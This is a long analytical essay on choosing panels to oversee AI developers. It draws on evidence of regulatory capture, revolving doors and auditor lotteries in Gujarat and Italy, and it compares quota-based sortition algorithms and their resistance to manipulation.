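Very little information about frontier AI models is public, but a panel member who used to work for the developer may know which safety tests the staff rushed and who will answer a question candidly. This is a good reason to let people with weak ties to the developer take part in oversight. It is less reassuring to outsiders, who can see that a tie exists but not whether anyone has used it to share information or do a favour.

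### Overseers may want to work for the companies they oversee

Many US patent examiners leave the government for much better-paid jobs at law firms that file patent applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random to examiners within a specialist unit, so examiners could not pick easy cases from firms they liked.

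Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. The difference remained when Tabakovic and Wollmann compared each examiner's decisions across firms, so it does not just reflect lenient examiners being more likely to leave. Patents granted to a future employer later received 21% to 27% fewer citations than others, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker inventions.

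An examiner might have joined a firm because its good applications impressed them. To test this, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms that never hired the examiner but had offices near the firm that did. Examiners who later left were also more generous to these neighbours, as one would expect if they wanted to work in that city and were trying to please several possible employers. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners.

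The prospect of a job in industry can bias an examiner without any explicit deal. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that bribery requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. With jobs, both sides can observe what happened to earlier officials and follow the custom of the industry. An AI evaluator who has watched colleagues friendly to a developer get well-paid jobs there can infer that the same treatment is available, even if nobody says so.

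Other studies have found no harm, or even a benefit. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that earlier research on bank examiners tended not to find capture. Research on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, found that private firms hired the tougher prosecutors. Credit analysts who later joined companies they had rated inflated ratings modestly, and one study found that the analysts who moved were more accurate overall. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that the effect differs between agencies.

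Much of the difference probably comes from what the future employer wants. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants someone who can build a strong case, and a prosecutor can show that skill by winning. A firm that files patent applications benefits each time an examiner grants one. AI developers might want both skill and leniency. They hire people who are good at finding faults in models, which gives an ambitious evaluator a reason to look hard, but they may be less keen to hire someone who has published a damaging conclusion about them. Career hopes could therefore make evaluators better at finding problems but more timid about reporting them.

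A developer can also reward an auditing firm with repeat business. (In an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, which the next section describes, researchers changed both who chose the auditors and who paid them.)

### Would a ban on ties exclude the experts?

If ties distort judgement, panels could bar everyone who has them. Developers can reply that this would leave panels of amateurs, because most people who understand advanced AI have worked for an AI company, taken money from one or trained alongside its staff.

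The Spanish data allow a rough test of this in another field. In smaller disciplines, a committee of seven contained on average 0.14 close ties to a given candidate, 0.42 colleagues and 0.33 weak ties. This means that about one eligible evaluator in 50 was a given candidate's adviser or co-author, and about one in eight had a direct tie of any kind. Excusing evaluators from judging people they knew would have cost little. But each committee judged every candidate in its exam. With 20 candidates and ties spread evenly, about a third of evaluators would have a close tie to somebody on the list, and more than 90% would have some direct tie. (Ties really cluster around well-connected people, so the true shares would be lower.)

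The developers' reply is therefore a strong objection to barring anyone with a tie to any AI company, but a weaker one to barring people only from judging companies to which they have close ties. A panel that oversees several developers could keep members with such ties and have them sit out the cases involving those companies. The Spanish professors' failure to withdraw suggests that someone other than the member concerned should apply the rule. Even the narrower rule might deprive panels of more expertise in AI than in Spain, because a handful of companies employ so many of the relevant experts.

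A strict ban may be worth some loss of expertise. Suppose it convinces outsiders that no allies remain, but leaves only candidates who are right 70% of the time, rather than 80% as in the running example. A panel of these candidates would be right about 90% of the time, compared with 98% for a panel of impartial experts. An outsider who thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that allies control the expert panel should find a "safe" verdict from the weaker panel more convincing. If the ban cut members' accuracy to 60%, the outsider would need to think that chance was above about 35% to prefer the weaker panel.

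This calculation makes the ban look slightly better than it is, because it leaves out "unsafe" verdicts, which are always more informative when they come from the expert panel. The weaker panel would also raise more false alarms, which matters to a developer that has to delay a product. And a ban on known ties could not guarantee a panel free of allies, as the optimistic stock analysts show.

A panel can keep some of the expertise without giving a vote to experts who have ties. It could question former employees as witnesses, on the record, and then deliberate without them. Excluding them from the deliberations matters because one well-connected evaluator in Spain could apparently sway a committee of seven.

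### Bias that develops after appointment

No selection method can prevent panel members from coming to like the people they inspect, or from thinking about their next job, once they start work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has worried about this since it began stationing resident inspectors at nuclear plants in 1978. These inspectors work at the plant every day and usually live nearby.

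The NRC's main safeguard is a limit on how long an inspector may stay at one plant. The limit was 3 years at first and 5 years from 1981, and in 1997 the agency was about to try 7 (Callan, 1997, *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*). In September 2025 the commissioners approved an increase to 10 years, which Safford (2025) attributes in *Staff Requirements* to continued difficulty in filling the posts. Hanson (2025) gave the same reason for voting in favour in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, noting that the old rule forced inspectors to move at least every 7 years.

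The NRC thus more than tripled the limit, citing money or staffing each time. In 1981 high mortgage rates made it expensive for inspectors to move, and the 7-year trial began as a budget cut that would save $1.75 million. Nobody seems to have shown that inspectors stay objective for 10 years, but the evidence for the shorter limits was weak too. Callan wrote that "past experience" indicated the 5-year rule had helped maintain objectivity, but gave no measurements. In November 1997 ordinary resident inspectors had been at their current plants for 1.4 years on average and senior ones for 2.1, so the rule can't have forced many of them to leave.

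The running example shows why measurements would help. Suppose a panel starts with no allies, and each impartial member has a 10% chance each year of becoming one. The chance that allies hold at least 5 of the 9 seats is 7% after 3 years, 29% after 5, 55% after 7 and 83% after 10. If the yearly chance is 2% instead, the chance of an allied majority is still only about 1% after 10 years. Whether a 10-year term is safe therefore depends on the yearly rate, which nobody has estimated for AI evaluators.

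Besides the limit, the NRC discourages inspectors from social activities that involve plant employees, and inspectors must disclose any earlier relationships with those employees (*Resident Inspector Program*, 2022). Under a manual that the NRC (2026) issued for nuclear fuel facilities, resident inspectors spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. An AI panel could copy this cheaply by having each member spend time each year examining a different developer.

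Rules for inspectors do not cover their managers. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) investigated senior managers who had discussed an electrical fire hazard with people from the nuclear industry without properly documenting the conversations. It found that these contacts had influenced a regulatory decision and cost the agency about $377,000. Rotating inspectors between plants would not have prevented this. Requiring panel members and their managers to log every contact with the developer might work better, provided that someone checks the logs.

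Shorter terms also send people back to the job market sooner. Of the 39 inspectors who left the resident programme in the 1997 financial year, 22 moved to other jobs at the NRC. But a panel with three-year terms, such as the UN's, has no other posts to offer its former members, so those who did not keep their old jobs will need new ones. The patent examiners favoured their future employers while they still worked for the government. A ban on joining a developer for some years after leaving the panel would weaken that motive, though Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that such bans can deter talented people from taking the post.

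## Choosing members by lottery

The main attraction of *sortition*, the practice of choosing people for a public task by lottery, is that it prevents the appointer from filling a panel with friends, either on purpose or by asking around for candidates. Courts in many countries draw jurors this way, and ancient Athens filled many of its offices by lot. Bagg, drawing on Oliver Dowlen's history of the practice, writes that the Athenians adopted lotteries mainly to make it hard for anyone to keep promoting themselves and their followers.

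### From pool to panel

The organiser of a lottery first decides who is eligible. For an AI panel, the rules might require experience in testing models and exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer. newDemocracy's *RD Note Appointments to Boards* (2022) describes two ways to then build a pool of candidates. One is to draw names from a whole community and invite those people to apply. The other is to let people put themselves forward and draw from that group, which suits posts that need particular skills and a lot of time. An expert AI panel would normally use the second.

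The organiser then draws nine names. If somebody declines, the replacement has to come from the draw as well, because otherwise the organiser could choose who fills the empty seat. A simple way to prevent this is to put all 60 names in random order at the start and work down the list.

In 2017 and 2018, an employee recruited seven members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly from personal contacts instead of following the procedure (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023, *Mini-Public Selection*). Activists who opposed the assembly's recommendations then questioned whether it had been biased towards certain outcomes.

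A properly run lottery protects a panel by stopping the appointer from using what it knows about the candidates. Bagg cites the political theorist Peter Stone's argument that any method that lets good reasons influence a choice also lets in bad ones, whereas a lottery excludes both. The developer can no longer pick its allies, but nobody can pick the best candidates either, or make sure that the panel includes someone who understands cybersecurity.

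A lottery also prevents anyone from knowing before the draw which members to bribe, lobby or offer a job. A developer with no allies in a pool of 60 would have to win over 30 people to have an even chance of a majority. Once the names are public, it needs to win over only the 5 members who make up a majority. It has less time to do this if the organiser holds the draw shortly before the work begins and the panel finishes quickly.

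### Control of the pool

With 15 allies among the 60 candidates, the chance that exactly *k* of the 9 seats go to allies is

$$P(k)=\frac{\binom{15}{k}\binom{45}{9-k}}{\binom{60}{9}}$$

Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution. The top of the fraction is the number of panels that combine *k* of the 15 allies with 9 − *k* of the 45 impartial candidates. The bottom is the number of all possible panels, about 14.8 billion. About 447 million of them, or 3.0%, contain exactly 5 allies. Adding the panels with 6, 7, 8 or 9 allies brings the chance of an allied majority to 3.6%, compared with 100% if the developer picked the members itself.

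The 3.6% figure understates the risk of a lottery, because allies can do harm without a majority. The average panel would have between 2 and 3 allies. If allies always vote "safe" and each impartial member is right 80% of the time, the panel would pass an unsafe system 26% of the time, compared with 2% for a panel with no allies. An outsider who thought a system was 50% likely to be safe should raise that to about 79% after a "safe" finding. The figure would stay at 50% if the developer had picked the panel, and would rise to 98% if the panel were impartial.

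These figures also hold only if the developer had no influence over the pool. If it fills half the pool with allies, they will get a majority 50% of the time, even if the draw is fair. The table gives the odds for four pools.

| Pool | Chance of an allied majority | Chance that the panel passes an unsafe system |
|---|---|---|
| 35 candidates, 5 of them allies (after a ban on ties to AI companies) | 0.04% | 11% |
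| 60 candidates, 15 of them allies (the original pool) | 3.6% | 26% |
| 45 candidates, 15 of them allies (a third of the impartial candidates decline) | 12% | 41% |
| 60 candidates, 30 of them allies (the developer fills half the pool) | 50% | 74% |

The top row uses the earlier example of a ban on ties to AI companies. The ban alone could not stop a hostile appointer from securing an allied majority, but combined with a lottery it cuts the chance of one to about 1 in 2,600. The ban removes the allies whom outsiders can identify, and the lottery prevents the appointer from choosing the others.

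A developer could influence the pool without appearing to cheat. It might persuade the organiser to require experience with the developer's unreleased models, which few people have unless the developer invited them to test one. It could encourage friendly academics to apply. An honest organiser could produce a similar pool by advertising only through well-connected people in the field. Outsiders who want to judge a lottery should therefore ask who wrote the eligibility rules, who could nominate candidates, and how many applicants the organiser turned away and why.

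Outsiders also need proof that the organiser held only one draw. If it secretly repeated the draw 20 times, it would have about an even chance of getting at least one panel with an allied majority, and it could announce that panel as the result.

### Refusals and small pools

Courts can compel jurors to serve, but nobody can compel an expert to join an AI panel. Organisers of citizens' assemblies have the same problem. They typically invite thousands of people at random and choose from those who agree, and Flanigan and colleagues warn that some groups agree more often than others. People who care little about climate change, for example, may not want to spend several weekends discussing it. A simple lottery among the volunteers would reproduce this imbalance. (Organisers usually correct it with quotas.)

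In the running example, the organiser replaces anyone who declines, so the panel is in effect drawn from the candidates who would accept. If all 15 allies would accept but a third of the impartial candidates would decline, the chance of an allied majority rises from 3.6% to 12%. If two-thirds of the impartial candidates would decline, it rises to 50%, the same as if the developer had filled half the pool itself.

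It is hard to predict which way refusals would bias a real AI panel. Critics of the industry might be especially keen to serve, but a developer can urge its friends to accept, and a busy professor with no strong views has little reason to give up months of research. Paying members well and compensating their employers would probably reduce refusals. The organiser could also publish how many people declined, so that outsiders can see how far down the list it went.

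A lottery works less well when few people are qualified. Suppose only 12 candidates understand the systems well enough to serve on a panel of 9, so each has a 75% chance of being chosen. A developer that starts with no allies would need to win over 5 members after the draw to have a majority. Before the draw, it would need to win over 6 of the 12 candidates to have an even chance of a majority, so keeping the membership unknown until then gives little protection. The developer could also get to know all 12 over the years.

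The pool for some AI posts may be much larger than that. The UN, for instance, could have identified all the well-qualified people among the 2,600 applicants to its scientific panel and chosen the 40 members from them by lot, which would have left much less room for favouritism. But that panel mostly assesses published research. Far fewer people can test an unreleased model, and many of them work for AI companies.

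### The Gujarat experiment

The best-known trial of randomly assigned overseers took place among factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required plants likely to cause heavy pollution to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for false reports, but the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings.

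Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years, 2009 and 2010. They worked with the regulator and studied 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The other 240 plants kept the old system, while 233 received a package of changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, from the licensed firms that had volunteered.
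- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

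To find out how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also rechecked some plants that still chose their own auditors, without warning those auditors. About 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant meeting the legal limit. For airborne particles, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the researchers found that 59% did. The invented readings tended to fall just below the limit, perhaps because a modest pass attracts less attention than an excellent one.

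The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some auditors still understated their readings. For airborne particles, 39% of reports were just below the limit, compared with 14% of rechecks.

Several firms that audited plants in both groups at the same time reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. This suggests that the improvement came mostly from changing the auditors' incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors. An auditor hired by a plant wants to be hired again, but one assigned by the researchers gains little from a reputation for leniency because the plant cannot choose its next auditor.

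About six months after the last audits, the plants' pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raise the 0.21 estimate, and capping extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

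The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. In over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity. It did so in less than 10% of cases where a plant was only slightly over. Honest audits changed behaviour at the plants most likely to face these penalties. An AI developer that faces no penalty for a bad report has much less reason to respond, and the White House accord sets no penalties.

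### Why the trial cannot isolate the lottery

Each treated plant received the whole package, so the trial cannot show the effect of random assignment alone. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, a plant could secretly pay its randomly assigned auditor for a good report. If plants still chose their auditors, rechecks would give auditors only a weak incentive to report accurately, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. A randomly assigned auditor who was paid too little might not take the measurements at all.

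There is some evidence that the other parts mattered. At the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy, the pollution that auditors reported at treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. The researchers had assigned auditors at random since the first year, so random assignment can't explain the jump. But they introduced the bonus at all treated plants at once, so no group had random assignment without the bonus, and another change at that time could have contributed.

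A longer policy report on the same project, Duflo and colleagues (2013), gives preliminary results from a second experiment, which raised government inspections from about two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. This makes it less likely that just any extra scrutiny would have cleaned up the plants.

The policy report recommends that the regulator assign auditors at random every year. A year may be too short for AI, because an evaluator could need months to learn how a developer trains and tests its models. Duflo and colleagues themselves suggest longer assignments where auditors must first invest in getting to know a client.

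The six companies in the White House accord could adopt a similar system by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body choose an auditor for each of them by lottery. This could work even with only a few qualified firms, because it removes the auditor's reason to please the developer and doesn't depend on a large pool to dilute the developer's allies. Rechecks would be harder to copy, because two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is deceptive, while two competent technicians who measure the same chimney should get similar readings. A bonus for agreement might then reward auditors for guessing what the second evaluator will say.

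### A national lottery for auditors in Italy

Italy has tried random assignment on a much larger scale. Professional auditors must review the budgets of Italian municipalities, and mayors used to choose these auditors. A law passed in August 2011 replaced the mayors' choice with a random draw. Each municipality switched when its current auditor's three-year term ended, at different times between 2012 and 2015. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared municipalities that had switched with those that had not yet switched.

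The draw broke many of the links between auditors and mayors. Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the municipality they audited, and afterwards less than 1% did. The share reappointed for a second term fell from 57% to 1%, and the share with the same surname as a local politician fell from 7% to 1%. Almost 14,000 new auditors joined the list, making up about 60% of the pool. Many of them may have seen no point in seeking such work while mayors chose people they knew.

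Municipal finances improved as well. Budget surpluses rose by 8%, spending on debt repayment by 9%, and local property tax revenue by more than 20%. The extra tax came mainly from better collection, not higher rates. Vannutelli suggests that mayors had been tolerating tax evasion by local voters and could no longer do so. The improvement was concentrated in places where the new auditor lived at least an hour away. It was also larger where the previous auditor had been in a first term, and so could still have hoped for reappointment.

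Italy's reform mainly changed how auditors were chosen, so it is better evidence than the Gujarat trial of what a lottery achieves on its own. But it also required auditors of larger municipalities to have a minimum level of experience. Vannutelli measured the state of municipal budgets, not whether auditors' reports were accurate. Italian auditors advise municipalities as well as checking them, so some of the improvement in budgets may have come from better advice.

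The Italian evidence on expertise is mixed. In small municipalities, the gains came largely from places that drew a newcomer instead of an auditor already in the system. The newcomers had never audited a municipality, but they had as much private-sector accounting experience as the others. Vannutelli adds in a later summary that the reform's effects increased with auditors' expertise, which suggests that avoiding bias may involve losing some information. General skill may have mattered more than familiarity with a particular municipality. An AI evaluator who has never worked with a given developer could still be good at finding its mistakes.

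The larger municipalities recovered some of their power in December 2019 without tampering with the draw. During budget negotiations with the national government, they won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee. In the running example, if the developer appoints one ally as chair and a lottery fills the other 8 seats, the chance of an allied majority rises from 3.6% to 8.1%. The chair may also set the agenda and draft the report. Outsiders should therefore check who appoints the chair and who can change the rules.

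### Ordinary citizens as overseers

The lotteries in Gujarat and Italy chose among professionals. If members were drawn from the whole population instead, a developer would find it nearly impossible to control the pool. If 1 citizen in 100 were the developer's ally, the chance of allies forming a majority on a panel of 9 would be about 1 in 80 million. Citizens would also have less to gain from pleasing the developer, since few of them could hope for a job there. Bagg points out that this leaves the developer with cash bribes and threats, which are easier to police than the prospect of a future career.

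Bagg argues that random citizens are better suited to oversight than to making laws. Lawmakers must decide which problems matter most and make trade-offs between policies, and nobody can learn to do this well in a few weeks. Citizens chosen by lot to write laws would depend on the staff who set their agenda and explain the issues, so powerful interests would try to capture the staff. Longer terms would give the citizens time to learn, but also time to build political careers and useful connections.

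Bagg proposes citizen oversight juries to decide a much narrower question, whether a particular official decision had favoured some private interest over the public's. Service would be compulsory and last a few days or weeks. As in a trial, advocates for each side would present the evidence, and the jury would answer yes or no under a standard of proof set in advance. It might have the power to overturn the decision or only to send it for further review. Jurors would get most of their information from openly partisan advocates, so they would not have to rely on supposedly neutral staff for it.

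The obvious objection is that random citizens know too little about AI. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which needs a quick assessment by people with specialised knowledge. In the running example, if each of 9 citizens is right 60% of the time, the panel will pass 27% of unsafe systems, about as many as experts drawn from the original pool would. But it will also reject 27% of safe systems, while the experts would reject less than 1%.

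Bagg replies that critics exaggerate jurors' difficulties with expert testimony. That may be true in courtrooms, but specialists found much of the evidence in METR's study of Anthropic ambiguous, and most trials don't depend on evidence like that. A better reply is that citizens could judge different questions, such as whether a developer had a good enough reason to redact part of a report, or whether a government agency dropped an investigation as a favour. Experts would still decide whether a model is dangerous. If citizens were right 80% of the time on their questions, they would do as well as the impartial experts in the example.

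Advocates would also reduce the citizens' dependence on staff, but only if both sides could see the evidence. A critic who has read only the redacted report cannot easily challenge the developer's account of what is missing. The jury would need an advocate who had access to the full text and no wish to please the developer, and someone would have to choose that advocate.

Bagg thinks the most serious risk is that another body with the power to block decisions will protect the status quo. For AI, this risk depends on which decisions the jury can review. A jury that can overturn only decisions to approve a system will add caution, but if developers can also ask it to overturn restrictions, they may use it to delay regulation.

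### Qualified lotteries for AI ethics boards

Drawing members by lot from a shortlist of competent people is a compromise between choosing experts and choosing citizens at random. In *The contested role of AI ethics boards in smart societies* (2023), Conti and Seele propose "qualified informed lotteries" for the boards that advise companies and public bodies on the ethics of AI. They are responding to accusations that such boards are a façade for companies that don't intend to change what they do. Their two-step model combines a lottery with the kind of public deliberation used in citizens' assemblies, and includes the people affected by AI in the process. They argue that this would make the boards more legitimate and reduce the industry's influence over them.

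A lottery might have helped Google's short-lived council. The company could truthfully have told its employees that it had not singled out Kay Coles James, though they might still have objected to eligibility rules that let her into the pool.

There is much less evidence for Conti and Seele's proposal than for randomly assigning auditors, and its success would depend on who draws up the shortlist. A developer that wrote its own list of 60 could fill half of it with allies and still hold a fair draw. Letting several groups nominate candidates would limit this. If the developer could name only a quarter of the pool and chose only allies, the chance of an allied majority would be the original 3.6%, as long as the other groups did not nominate any allies by mistake.

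## Lotteries with quotas for different groups

Even a fair draw from an honestly assembled pool can produce a lopsided panel. Suppose the 60 candidates in the running example are 20 people from the AI industry, 20 university researchers and 20 people from governments and nonprofits. If the organiser draws 9 names from the whole pool, there is a 38% chance that one of these groups gets 5 or more seats, and a 5.5% chance that at least one group gets none. Outsiders who see six people from the AI industry on a panel cannot easily tell whether this happened by chance or because someone rigged the draw.

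A *stratified lottery* avoids this by requiring set numbers of members from named groups. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (Ebadian and Micha, 2024) describes the simplest version, in which the organiser holds a separate draw within each group and gives each group seats in proportion to its size. In the running example, the organiser draws 3 names from each group of 20.

Separate draws become impractical when several traits matter. Four traits with three categories each would make 81 combinations, but the panel has only 9 seats. Organisers therefore usually set *quotas* for each trait separately. A quota is the minimum or maximum number of seats that a group may hold. One member can then count towards several quotas, for instance as a university researcher, a Brazilian and a sceptic about AI risk.

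### Why quotas make the chances unequal

Most of what researchers know about quotas comes from citizens' assemblies, whose organisers invite people at random and then choose from those who agree to take part. As Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) explain in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, software chooses the members by lottery, subject to quotas that roughly match the population. A 40-person panel might need between 19 and 21 women, for example. The quotas correct for the fact that some groups, such as college graduates, agree more often than others.

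A candidate's *selection probability* is their chance of getting a seat in the draw. In a simple lottery it is the same for everyone, so with 9 seats and 60 candidates, each has a 15% chance. Quotas make these chances unequal whenever a group's share of the seats differs from its share of the pool.

Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies*, give an example with numbers based on a real assembly. A panel on climate policy has 10 seats. Because 20% of the population is less concerned about climate change, that group gets 2 seats and the more concerned group gets 8. But only 4 of the 100 volunteers are less concerned. Each of them has a 50% chance of a seat (2 in 4), while each of the other 96 has about an 8% chance (8 in 96).

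A simple lottery would treat all 100 volunteers equally, but it would have a 65% chance of selecting nobody from the less concerned group. The quota prevents this but gives people a reason to lie. If one of the 96 claims to be less concerned, their chance of selection rises from 8% to 40% (2 in 5). If selected, they also take a seat meant for the less concerned group. The organiser cannot check what somebody really thinks about climate change. Flanigan and colleagues point out that no method of drawing the panel can remove this incentive, because filling the quotas from a skewed pool always gives some groups better chances than others.

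### Rules for setting the chances

If the quotas cover a single trait and fix the exact number of seats, each person's chance is their group's seats divided by the group's size. With several traits, many different lotteries can satisfy the same quotas, and the organiser has to pick one. Older software filled the seats one at a time and was designed mainly to avoid breaking a quota. The 2021 study by Flanigan and colleagues found that a widely used program of this kind left some volunteers with almost no chance of selection in nine of the ten assemblies they examined. In the largest, 1,727 volunteers competed for 110 seats. The average chance was 6.4%, but at least one person had a chance of no more than 0.03%.

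Their alternative, called Leximin, makes the lowest chance of selection as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. In that assembly, it raised the lowest chance to 2.6%. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, had used Leximin for more than 40 panels.

Leximin doesn't limit how high a volunteer's chance of selection can be, so a well-chosen lie can make selection certain. An invented pool, adapted from an example by Baharav and Flanigan (2024) in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, shows how. A 10-seat panel must have five academics and five people from industry. Five members must be worried about catastrophic AI risk and five must not be. The 100 volunteers are 25 unworried people from industry, 25 worried academics and 50 unworried academics. Everyone from industry is unworried, so the five industry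 members fill the unworried quota and none of the 50 unworried academics can ever get a seat.

Now one of the 50 falsely claims to be a worried person from industry. The panel can include this liar with one of the 49 other unworried academics. The only way to raise the chances of those 49 is to seat the liar more often, so leximin seats the liar every time, which gives each of the 49 a chance of 1 in 49. Flanigan and colleagues proved that a lone liar can go from no chance of a seat to a guaranteed one in this way, however large the pool is.

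Another rule, Minimax, keeps the highest chance as low as the quotas allow. It cuts the liar's chance to 19%, the same as for each volunteer in the two groups of 25. But it sets no lower limit on anyone's chance. When Baharav and Flanigan tried it on data from nine real assemblies, it left at least one volunteer with a zero or near-zero chance in eight of them.

Baharav and Flanigan designed a third rule, Goldilocks, to avoid both extremes. It chooses the lottery with the lowest value of

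$$\frac{\text{max}}{\text{average}}+\gamma\cdot\frac{\text{average}}{\text{min}}$$

where max, average and min are the highest, average and lowest selection probabilities in the pool. The value rises if anyone's chance is far above the average or far below it, and the number γ sets how much weight the low chances get. Baharav and Flanigan mostly use γ = 1. In the invented pool, where the average chance is 10%, this gives the liar 70%, or seven times the average, and each of the 49 about 1.4%, or a seventh of it.

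| Rule | Liar's chance, 100 volunteers | Chance of each of the other 49 | Liar's chance, 1,000 volunteers in the same proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 2.0% | 100% |
| Minimax | 19% | 0.4% | 2% |
| Goldilocks (γ = 1) | 70% | 1.4% | 22% |

A chance of 70% is still a large reward for a lie, but under Goldilocks it shrinks as the pool grows. Baharav and Flanigan proved that if *c* people in a pool of *n* lie together under Goldilocks, none of them can raise their chance by more than an amount of order √*c*/*n*. ("Of order" leaves out a constant multiplier.) Under Leximin the gain can be of order *c*/*n*. The difference matters most when there are many liars. If a tenth of the pool lies, *c*/*n* stays at a tenth however many people volunteer, while √*c*/*n* falls by a factor of 10 each time the pool grows by a factor of 100.

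The limit holds only if everyone had some chance of a seat before anyone lied, which was not true of the 50 unworried academics. It also requires that plenty of volunteers share even the rarest combination of traits in the pool. The limit is the larger of √*c*/*n* and 1/(*m* − *c*), where *m* is the number of people with the rarest combination. For it to hold, *m* must be at least the number of seats plus the number of liars. Organisers of a citizens' assembly can try to meet this condition by sending out more invitations. An AI panel with 60 candidates and quotas on four traits almost certainly could not meet it, because many candidates would be the only one with their combination of traits.

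In seven of the nine real assemblies, the lowest and highest chances of selection that Goldilocks gave anyone were both within 10% of the best any rule could achieve. In four of those seven, however, no rule could have lowered the highest chance, because the quotas made at least one person certain of a seat. In the hardest case, Goldilocks's highest chance was 38% above the minimum possible, whereas Leximin's was three and a half times the minimum.

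Anyone who plans quotas for an AI panel should worry about candidates who are certain to be selected. If only one candidate can satisfy a quota, everyone who has seen the pool knows that this person will be on the panel, so the lottery no longer protects them from bribes and lobbying before the draw.

### Making every valid panel equally likely

*Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) proposes giving every panel that satisfies the quotas the same chance of selection. Statisticians call this the maximum-entropy distribution, where entropy is a measure of randomness. In principle, the organiser could draw entire panels at random from the pool until one satisfies the quotas.

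This would work in the running example, where about one in ten of the 14.8 billion possible panels has 3 members from each group of 20. Drawing 3 names separately from each group is easier and gives the same result. Real assemblies have so many quotas that trial and error would take far too long, so de Azevedo and Gölz wrote software that counts the valid panels and picks one at random. It produced a panel in 78 of 86 real cases. The eight failures all had quotas on at least eight traits.

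The advantage of maximum entropy for distrustful outsiders is that the quotas alone determine the lottery, so the organiser has no choice to make between lotteries. Leximin and Goldilocks fix each person's chance of a seat, but many different lotteries can produce the same chances, and which one the organiser gets depends on technical details of the software. The software usually spreads the probability over a small number of panels, so two candidates might always be selected together, or never. Under maximum entropy, a briber also has to plan for the widest possible range of panels.

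The drawback is that some people have a worse chance of selection. Across 47 assemblies, the lowest chance averaged 3.4% under maximum entropy, compared with 8.0% under Leximin and 7.7% under Goldilocks. The highest chance averaged 91%, somewhat lower than under the other two. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that their method is as resistant to lying as any can be, under assumptions like those in the earlier research. But small pools are still a problem. The liar in the invented pool would have a 74% chance with 100 volunteers and 17% with 1,000, close to the results for Goldilocks.

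### When members drop out

A panel that satisfies every quota when it is drawn may no longer do so when it meets, because members drop out. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, looked at 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, racial minorities, and people with little education or insecure housing dropped out more often than others. Many organisers keep alternates on standby, but have to pick them before knowing who will leave.

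Assos and colleagues use past records to estimate each panel member's chance of leaving, then pick the alternates expected to best repair the quotas. In simulations of three US assemblies, having half as many alternates as panel members restored the quotas about as well as drawing on the whole remaining pool. These simulations assumed that the estimates were right, and no method was clearly the best on the actual dropouts. The method also picks alternates without any randomness. They warn that this could make the process much easier to manipulate, since someone who can guess which traits the organiser wants in reserve could claim to have them.

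Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, instead choose a panel that should still roughly meet its quotas after some members leave. They let the organiser set upper and lower limits on each person's chance of selection. The method also allows for wrong estimates and for members who leave together. However, keeping the chances nearly equal led to larger quota breaches. In data from six Australian assemblies, removing the limits reduced the worst expected breach of a quota by 30% to 80% of that group's maximum number of seats.

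Experts are especially likely to leave together. If one large AI company forbade its staff to do outside work, every panel member it employed would have to resign at the same time. A developer could also cause a vacancy by offering a critic a job. When the quotas are based on a single trait, the organiser can simply keep a separate randomly ordered list for each group and fill any vacancy from the same group's list. If replacements could come from anywhere in the pool, a few resignations could undo the quotas.

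### Traits that are hard to check

Assemblies mostly set quotas on traits such as age, gender and education. For an AI panel, outsiders are more likely to care about members' employers, funding, nationality and views on AI risk. A passport shows nationality, and a university can confirm that somebody works there. Past consulting and private donations are harder to trace, and nobody can directly check a person's opinions.

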